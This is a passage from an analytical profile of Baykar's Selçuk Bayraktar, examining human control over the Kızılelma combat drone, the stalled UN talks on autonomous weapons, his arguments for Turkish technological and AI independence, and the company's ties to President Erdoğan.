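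Bayraktar presented Kızılelma to NATO parliamentarians in the summer of 2026, calling it a robot and claiming that it could do everything a piloted fighter can, and more. This need not contradict what he said in 2023, because an operator on the ground can decide when to fire even if nobody sits in the cockpit. Bayraktar can consistently want to replace pilots and keep people in charge of weapons. But a fighter pilot's job includes deciding to shoot, so "everything" could include that decision too.

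The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists this presentation as an "AI hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. The entry, *AI-Enabled Combat Drones Revolutionize Warfare, Raise Security Concerns*, carries little weight as a judgment, because a machine produced the summary and classification, and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. The summary also appears to describe Kızılelma as having been used in the war in Ukraine, months before the aircraft entered service anywhere.

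Bayraktar's firmest statement on lethal decisions is secondhand. Stickney, in the trade blog article *Turkish Drone Manufacturer Unveils Next-Gen Military Drones Equipped with AI*, quotes him as saying, "The operator must always be in charge of firing decisions." In the same quotation, Bayraktar says AI may guide but not decide. Stickney gives no date, occasion or interviewer, so the exact wording can't be relied on, although the meaning is consistent with what Bayraktar told Reuters and Demirören.

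"Purview" is looser than "in charge". Human purview could cover software that proposes each attack and waits for a person to approve it, but also software that attacks unless a person stops it in time. Only the first arrangement fits the statement that Stickney quotes.

### When the link fails or time runs short

Suppose Kızılelma is tracking an enemy fighter when jamming cuts its link to the operator. It could fly home, which would preserve human control but let an enemy end any mission with a jammer. It could attack only targets the operator approved before the link failed, though the situation may have changed since then, and the risk of that grows with time. Or it could choose new targets itself, which would mean that no person decides on the attack.

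Bayraktar told The New Yorker that jamming made Türkiye "one of the hottest places to fly". But in his remarks to Reuters and Demirören, and in those that Stickney quotes, he doesn't say what Kızılelma would do if it lost its link. A 2012 US Defense Department directive prohibited some of the department's own unmanned aircraft, if they lost their link, from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already chosen.

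Bayraktar's boldest claim, that Kızılelma can do everything a piloted fighter does, would be false if an operator had to approve every shot. A pilot whose radio fails can still identify an enemy and shoot, but a Kızılelma cut off by heavy jamming couldn't get approval to fire. Better links would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

The operator may also have too little time to decide. Two jets flying head-on at 800 km/h each would close the 30-mile distance of the F-16 test in about 108 seconds. An operator could check the target and approve a shot in that time, but during a 20-second check the jets would get almost 9 km closer, and the enemy might fire first. From 2 km apart, they would meet in four and a half seconds, too little time for a careful decision over a radio link.

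This makes his praise of machine speed awkward. Stickney also quotes him as saying that a machine becomes "far superior" if engineers can program air combat like chess. That advantage is greatest in a close dogfight, where waiting for a person would lose most of it. The obvious compromise is to have a person approve the attack on a particular aircraft while software handles the manoeuvres and timing. This would work in many long-range fights, which is where Baykar has done its testing. It would work less well when several unknown aircraft arrive together.

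Human control becomes harder still when one operator supervises several aircraft. If an operator supervised ten and each needed a decision once a minute, the operator would have six seconds per decision. People under such time pressure tend to accept what the machine proposes. In March 2003 an American Patriot system misclassified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew, with little time to question the classification, approved the launch, and both men in the jet died.

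### The debate at the United Nations

These problems are central to the international argument over autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross defines roughly as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people can't adequately predict and on those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use, with people supervising and able to step in. On the website that hosts its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls for new international law to ensure human control over force.

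If an operator really approves every shot, Kızılelma falls outside the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. If its software chose targets, the proposed ban on attacking people would not settle whether it could be used against other fighter aircraft, because they are military objects. Limits on where and when it could attack would matter more. An air force might authorise the aircraft to attack anything that enters a marked zone within the next 20 minutes. That might be defensible over an empty stretch of sea in wartime, but it would be reckless under an airline route.

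Campaigners also make the argument in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. A court can try a pilot who unlawfully shoots down an airliner, but not a program that does the same. The usual reply is that the commander who sends the aircraft remains responsible. This reply is convincing when the commander could foresee what the software would do, but much less so when neither the commander nor the engineers could.

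Türkiye has been reluctant to accept a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2018 campaigners counted it among a dozen states that opposed negotiating one, and in 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject. A UN panel had reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, and that its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to its operator. STM replied that an operator has to press the button. The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone without an operator's order, but the dispute illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to establish who decided to attack.

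The latest attempt to write rules, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, two days after Baykar's first delivery. The treaty has 128 member states. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

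The conference did not agree to formal negotiations. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and Stanciuc reports that Russia did so. Activists also blamed the United States, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the better case on substance, since the decision does not restrict any weapon.

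For now, human control over Kızılelma therefore depends largely on Baykar and its customers. Baykar updates the TB2's software several times a month, and if it updates Kızılelma in the same way, it could add or remove an approval step without visibly changing the aircraft. Mark Cancian, a procurement specialist at an American think tank, told The New Yorker that Turkish arms sales came with "really no restrictions on use". Even if Bayraktar means what he says about operators, Indonesia will decide how to use its 12 aircraft.

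## Technological independence and the family tie to President Erdoğan

Bayraktar wants Türkiye to develop its own technology because he believes that foreign suppliers can otherwise coerce it. He made this case in his 2022 essay on the National Technology Initiative, and in 2026 he extended it from aircraft to data and artificial intelligence. His critics ask how much Baykar owes to the state that his father-in-law, President Erdoğan, leads.

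### Three hundred years of "learned helplessness"

Bayraktar begins the essay by crediting his civilization with founding science, citing the mathematician al-Khwarizmi and al-Jazari, a medieval builder of automatic machines. He argues that this civilization had lost its "organic ties" to science by the sixteenth or seventeenth century, and that Turkish society must now shake off "more than three hundred years of learned helplessness". He considers the ability to develop technology as important to a society as literacy.

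He then tells the stories of two Turkish aviation pioneers. Vecihi Hürkuş built an aircraft in 1924 with parts captured from Greek forces, flew it without a certificate because officials would not issue one, and was punished. Nuri Demirağ founded an aircraft factory in Istanbul in 1936. After a crash on a test flight, the domestic customer cancelled its order, the authorities banned exports, and the factory closed in 1944. Bayraktar offers these stories as lessons for a country that wants independence, but in both cases Turkish officials stood in the way. The stories are good evidence that a state can stifle its own inventors, but they provide little evidence about foreign suppliers.

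His best example of foreign dependence is the shortage of ventilators in 2020. Some parts came from Germany and others from the United States, and he says no country could build the machines because all governments banned the export of components. That is exaggerated, since China exported many ventilators and American carmakers built them too. But governments did restrict exports, and domestic skill helped Baykar and three other Turkish companies, one of which already had a prototype, get a ventilator ready for mass production in 14 days. Bayraktar also writes that countries could have solved the problem by cooperating, which is an argument for reliable partners as much as for self-sufficiency.

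His remedy is to change society, because "one swallow does not make a summer". The T3 Foundation, whose board he chairs, runs TEKNOFEST so that children will "come and touch a plane" and perhaps work on a space programme later. In 2022 more than 600,000 young people in 149,000 teams applied to 40 contests, from rockets to microchips. The foundation's technology workshops, which two ministries and the state research council support, reached more than 18,000 students across all 81 provinces. These figures show great interest in technology, but not how many contestants later built anything that Türkiye used to import.

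### Data centres, phones and minds

According to Anadolu Ajansı, Bayraktar told the Türkiye AI Summit in Istanbul on 13 June 2026 that the greatest threat to the country's independence was "techno-capitalist global domination", not an army on its border. He said this domination had entered supply chains, data centres and the devices in people's pockets. He had said almost the same at a defence fair on 9 May, according to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye's Baykar chairman calls for 'Technological Solidarity Alliance' against tech monopolies* (2026).

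Bayraktar's argument has two parts. The first is that whoever makes a device can tamper with it or withhold it. He pointed to bombs hidden in consumer electronics, an example he had already used in 2024. The second is that companies can influence people by collecting data on them. AI then selects whatever will keep each person on the screen for "10 more seconds", usually something that provokes anger, fear or pleasure. He compared the effect to heroin and said that a monopoly on data meant the capture of minds and wills "from a single centre".

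Bayraktar's argument about supply is stronger than his claim that platforms capture minds. Platforms do rank posts to hold attention, but it is harder to show that they capture minds. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. The experiment did not test addiction, and three months may be too short to detect a slow effect, but the result counts against the strongest version of Bayraktar's claim.

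He wants Türkiye to insist on open-source software, build its own open hardware and keep its data inside its borders, according to Gazete Vatan's *Selçuk Bayraktar'dan Yapay Zeka Zirvesi'nde net mesaj* (2026). Anyone can inspect open-source code, and a foreign company can't easily take it away. At the May fair he also recommended federated learning, a way to train one AI model on data held in several places. For example, hospitals can train a shared model to detect tumours without their scans leaving the hospitals. A coordinator sends each hospital the same model, and each trains it on its own scans and sends back only the changed parameters. The coordinator averages these, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and repeats the process. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of the data from the parameters, so the method needs further protection.

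Keeping data in Turkey protects it from foreign governments but not from the Turkish government, which blocked Wikipedia from 2017 to 2020. *Selçuk Bayraktar Advocates for Digital Sovereignty in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the June speech, says he highlighted a Turkish language model, T3AI, and a digital encyclopedia, KÜRE, as reliable sources of knowledge that remain under national oversight. If the danger is one centre controlling what people know, a national centre also needs independent checks, and the reports of his speech mention none.

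### An alliance against monopolies

To counter the size of the American companies, Bayraktar proposes a "Technological Solidarity Alliance", in which Türkiye would share advanced technology with "friendly, brotherly and oppressed" peoples. Together, he said, they could tear apart the monopolies' "spider web". *The Weapon in Your Pocket*, a commentary from SETA, a think tank close to the Turkish government, describes the alliance as decentralised and open-source.

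Pooling makes economic sense because no middle-sized country can easily pay for the chips, data and engineers that a leading AI model needs, and several countries could share the cost. But the proposal is still a slogan, as the reports name no members, budget or rules. Yeni Şafak says Bayraktar wants it to go beyond formal partnerships to a change in "mentality and vision".

If, as Bayraktar argues, a country that relies on foreign suppliers can be coerced, then a country that relies on Baykar for software updates and spare parts is open to pressure from Ankara. An alliance in his sense would have to let partners keep their aircraft flying even when Türkiye disapproved of what they did. Baykar would have to give them source code, designs and the right to make parts, which it has good reason to guard because it depends on exports.

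### The printing press and 20 tests a day

In November 2026, at the conference of the aircraft maker TUSAŞ, Bayraktar compared AI to the printing press. The press put scribes out of work, he said, so engineers should stop being scribes and turn to "writing poetry" and producing ideas. He told them to mount the new technology as they would a horse.

*Selçuk Bayraktar'dan kritik uyarı* (Akça, 2026) gives a fuller account of the talk, including a remark that weakens the comparison. Bayraktar said that the new machine is also very good at evaluating ideas and now produces formal mathematical proofs. A printing press could do neither, so the scribes could move to work that it could not do. Engineers may not have that option for long. On manual work, Bayraktar said that robots will take over more of aircraft assembly, where the surroundings are controlled, but that it will be some time before they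 can repair the pipes in an unfamiliar building.

He also repeated a principle from his 2022 essay, that how you do something matters more than what you do, and why you do it matters most. In the essay he illustrated this with the ventilators, some of which went to Somalia as gifts. He wrote that the machine was "soulless" and that the wish to help a stranger breathe gave it meaning.

Most of his figures concerned speed and sales. Kartal reported that Baykar carries out "perhaps" 20 different tests a day with 20 aircraft, working closely with the weapons and electronics makers Roketsan and Aselsan and the state research council. That would be about 5,000 tests in a year of 250 working days. The number is plausible for a company that flies many aircraft, but it is a better measure of activity than of progress because Bayraktar counts a new weapon and a new software feature equally.

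He said that Baykar earns 90% of its revenue from exports. His brother Haluk gave matching figures for 2023 in a 2024 interview with the business magazine Capital, which Baykar republished. He put exports at about $1.8 billion out of $2 billion in revenue. A company that exports this much can survive a year of low Turkish defence spending, but it needs foreign buyers and, when its aircraft contain foreign parts, the consent of foreign governments.

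### Engines, cameras and chips

Türkiye has good reason to fear embargoes. The United States stopped arms sales to it from 1975 to 1978, after the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. In 2019 the United States expelled Türkiye from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and in 2020 it imposed sanctions on the Turkish defence procurement agency.

Canada's embargo hit Baykar hardest. The TB2 found and marked its targets with a Canadian camera, the Wescam MX-15D. In October 2020, while Azerbaijan was using TB2s in Karabakh, Canada suspended exports of the camera, and in April 2021 it cancelled the permits because Türkiye had let Azerbaijan use the equipment in the war. The Canadian owner of Rotax, the Austrian company that made the TB2's engine, also stopped delivering engines to countries where it could not be sure how buyers would use them.

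In November 2020 a TB2 fired a weapon using a Turkish camera from Aselsan, and Baykar went on to its best sales years. This supports Bayraktar's argument, because foreign suppliers did cut Türkiye off and Turkish engineers had a replacement almost ready. It also shows that the TB2 became famous while it still depended on imported parts.

Haluk played down the engine in the Capital interview, saying that it made up less than 1% of the TB2's added value. That share is the wrong measure of dependence, because the aircraft can't fly without an engine, however little it costs. By his own figures, Baykar needed about 450 engines a year, 200 as spares for the TB2 fleet and 250 for new aircraft. The company had developed its own engine, the BM100, and planned to make 20 in 2024, less than 5% of what it needed. The larger TB3 has used a Turkish engine from the start.

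Jet engines are harder, because their turbine blades must stay strong in gas hotter than the metal's melting point. Kızılelma flies with Ukrainian engines made by companies based in Zaporizhzhia, which Russia has bombed repeatedly, so even a friendly supplier can fail without an embargo. Haluk promised $300 million for engine production over five years and a Turkish engine for Kızılelma by 2028. His forecasts are doubtful, because in the same interview he aimed for at least 12 Kızılelmas in 2024 and about 48 by 2026, but Baykar delivered the first three in November 2026.

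According to Akça, Bayraktar told the TUSAŞ engineers that Türkiye could make nearly everything from composite materials to advanced missiles, but that full independence also required jet engines, advanced graphics processors (GPUs) and nuclear energy. GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. He called them the engine of the new age and warned that Türkiye's progress would stall because, one way or another, it would not be able to buy them.

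This fear is reasonable too. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Türkiye, though it withdrew the rule that May. Replacing these chips with domestic ones would be far harder than building a camera. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, and they rely on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. An open-source chip design does not help a country without a factory that can make it.

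In June Bayraktar had suggested a way around the problem. He compared the giant data centres to the pyramids of the pharaohs and said that the human brain had discovered the laws of physics on 20 watts. He argued that better methods were already letting machines achieve more with less computing power. That is true, but the companies with the most chips can use the same methods and stay ahead, so his November warning is more realistic.

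### "Machines and machine people"

In the June speech Bayraktar also warned of an invasion by "machines and machine people", who know no faith, love, mercy or freedom. He said a machine does not suffer and never asks why. Yet about two weeks later he promoted Kızılelma, which carries missiles, to visiting NATO parliamentarians, calling it a robot and a different species. The remarks also appeared in Haber7's *Muharebe havacılığında devrim! Bayraktar* (2026).

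The two positions are compatible if his target is the people who own the machines. The "techno-monsters" of the June speech are companies, and "machine people" are humans who have lost their compassion. His signed foreword to the Turkish Academy of Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence and National Technology Reflections* (2026) supports this reading. He writes that technology monopolies treat war, peace and human life as "optimization problems", and that technology becomes an instrument of destruction in the hands of someone "without heart". On this view a robot has no morals of its own, so a greedy monopoly would use it for domination while a just nation could use it for defence. The ventilator story in his essay rests on the same idea, so he did not invent the idea to defend Kızılelma.

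But this reading makes everything depend on the purpose of whoever holds the weapon, and Baykar sells to dozens of governments. In January 2022 an Ethiopian drone strike on a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, in the Tigray region, killed at least 57 civilians. Human Rights Watch identified remnants of a Turkish guided bomb of a type the TB2 carries. In October 2023 Bayraktar accepted Mali's highest honour from Assimi Goïta, who had seized power in a coup, as Baykar's *Detailed Biography* records. If purpose matters more than technique, a seller should be able to say which purposes would rule out a sale. Bayraktar's speeches and essay set no such limit.

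Bayraktar describes machines as unable to feel mercy or ask why. If so, compassion has to come from a person at the moment of attack. His argument therefore requires human control over the use of force, and the good motives of the drones' makers in Istanbul can't replace it.

### What Baykar owes to the state

Critics allege that Baykar has been favoured in contracts, incentives and export diplomacy since Bayraktar married President Erdoğan's daughter Sümeyye in 2016. The company replies that its aircraft predate the marriage. It is right about the dates, since the army ordered Baykar's Mini drones in 2006 and accepted the first TB2s in 2014.

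Bayraktar adds that officials obstructed the family in those years. In 2009, he writes, the authorities kept barring Baykar from runways, all of which were state-owned. When the TB1, the TB2's predecessor, landed itself at night in front of official delegations, some of the officials refused to record the landing as automatic and tried to have Haluk arrested when he protested. Bayraktar is an interested party, but his account fits The Intercept's report that much of the military preferred foreign drones. Erdoğan was already prime minister at the time, so his party's hold on power did not guarantee Baykar the cooperation of officials.

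None of this settles what happened after 2016, when Baykar grew most. Since December 2017 the agency that buys Türkiye's weapons has reported directly to the president, so Bayraktar's father-in-law oversees one of Baykar's main customers. This is a conflict of interest on its face, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Turkish law exempts many defence purchases from ordinary public tender rules, so outsiders can't check whether Baykar beat its rivals on price and quality. Favouritism in contracts remains an allegation, and secrecy makes it hard to prove or dismiss.

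Critics had pointed to an incentive of 600 million lira for Baykar. Haluk told Capital that the company had never received "a single cent" in cash grants from the government or taken out a bank loan, and that it paid for all its projects itself. He called the incentive a tax cut open to any company, including foreign ones, that invested in certain areas. He also said that Baykar had paid 6.4 billion lira in tax the previous year, and that he and Selçuk were the country's top individual taxpayers.

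He is right that a tax cut differs from a cash injection, since a company has to earn money before it can benefit. But forgoing 600 million lira in tax costs the treasury as much as a grant of the same size. The sum was about 9% of the tax Baykar paid that year, which is useful but too small to explain the company's success. Baykar's high tax payments show that it is profitable, but not how it won its contracts.

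The claim that Baykar is self-financed is plausible for a company with $2 billion in revenue, but it covers only Baykar's own spending. State-backed institutions developed much of what its aircraft carry, including Roketsan's bombs and Aselsan's radar. Haluk also said that payments to Baykar make up less than 1% of Turkish defence and security spending. That share can still matter to Baykar, whose sales in Türkiye brought in about $200 million in 2023 by his figures.

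Erdoğan's help with exports is publicly documented. After visiting Angola, Togo and Nigeria in October 2021, he said that people everywhere he went in Africa asked about drones. In July 2023, Erdoğan and the Saudi crown prince attended the signing in Jeddah of Baykar's largest export contract. Haluk put its value at more than $3 billion, although he misdated it to August 2022.

Presidents and prime ministers of many countries promote their arms makers in this way, and Erdoğan has also promoted Turkish companies with no tie to the family. Buyers also had reason to choose the TB2 because it was cheap and had performed well in combat. Evidence of favouritism would have to show that Baykar received more help than a rival with an equally good product, such as state-controlled TUSAŞ, which makes the Anka drone. Nobody outside the government has the records needed for that comparison.

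Bayraktar also influences Erdoğan's government. According to TURKSAM's *Turkiye unveils its artificial intelligence roadmap* (2026), the government drew up its AI plan for 2026 to 2030 within the framework of the National Technology Initiative. That initiative, which Bayraktar promotes, is now state policy, and he spoke at the summit where the president announced the AI plan.

### Talk of a successor

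Turkish and foreign commentators have named Bayraktar as a possible successor to Erdoğan, along with the president's son Bilal and the foreign minister, Hakan Fidan. Erdoğan's term ends in 2028, and the constitution bars another unless parliament calls an early election or changes the rules. Bayraktar has never held elected office, and the speculation about him rests on his fame, his marriage and his following among young people.

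In his essay, Bayraktar calls himself a "technology leader" whose role is no different from his colleagues'. That description is modest, but it does not rule out a political career. His 2026 speeches deal with addiction, faith, foreign policy and the national character, which are unusual subjects for a chief technology officer. In them he sets out a programme for the country but, as reported, does not say that he wants to lead it.

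TEKNOFEST has political value. Earlier festivals in Türkiye took place in late summer or autumn, but the 2023 Istanbul festival opened on 27 April, less than three weeks before the presidential election, and Erdoğan spoke there. The timing helped him because he was campaigning on Turkish-made weapons, but this does not prove that the organisers chose the date for that reason.

If Bayraktar became president, he would oversee both the agency that buys Baykar's aircraft and the ministry that licenses their export. Selling his shares would remove only part of the conflict of interest, because his brother runs the company.
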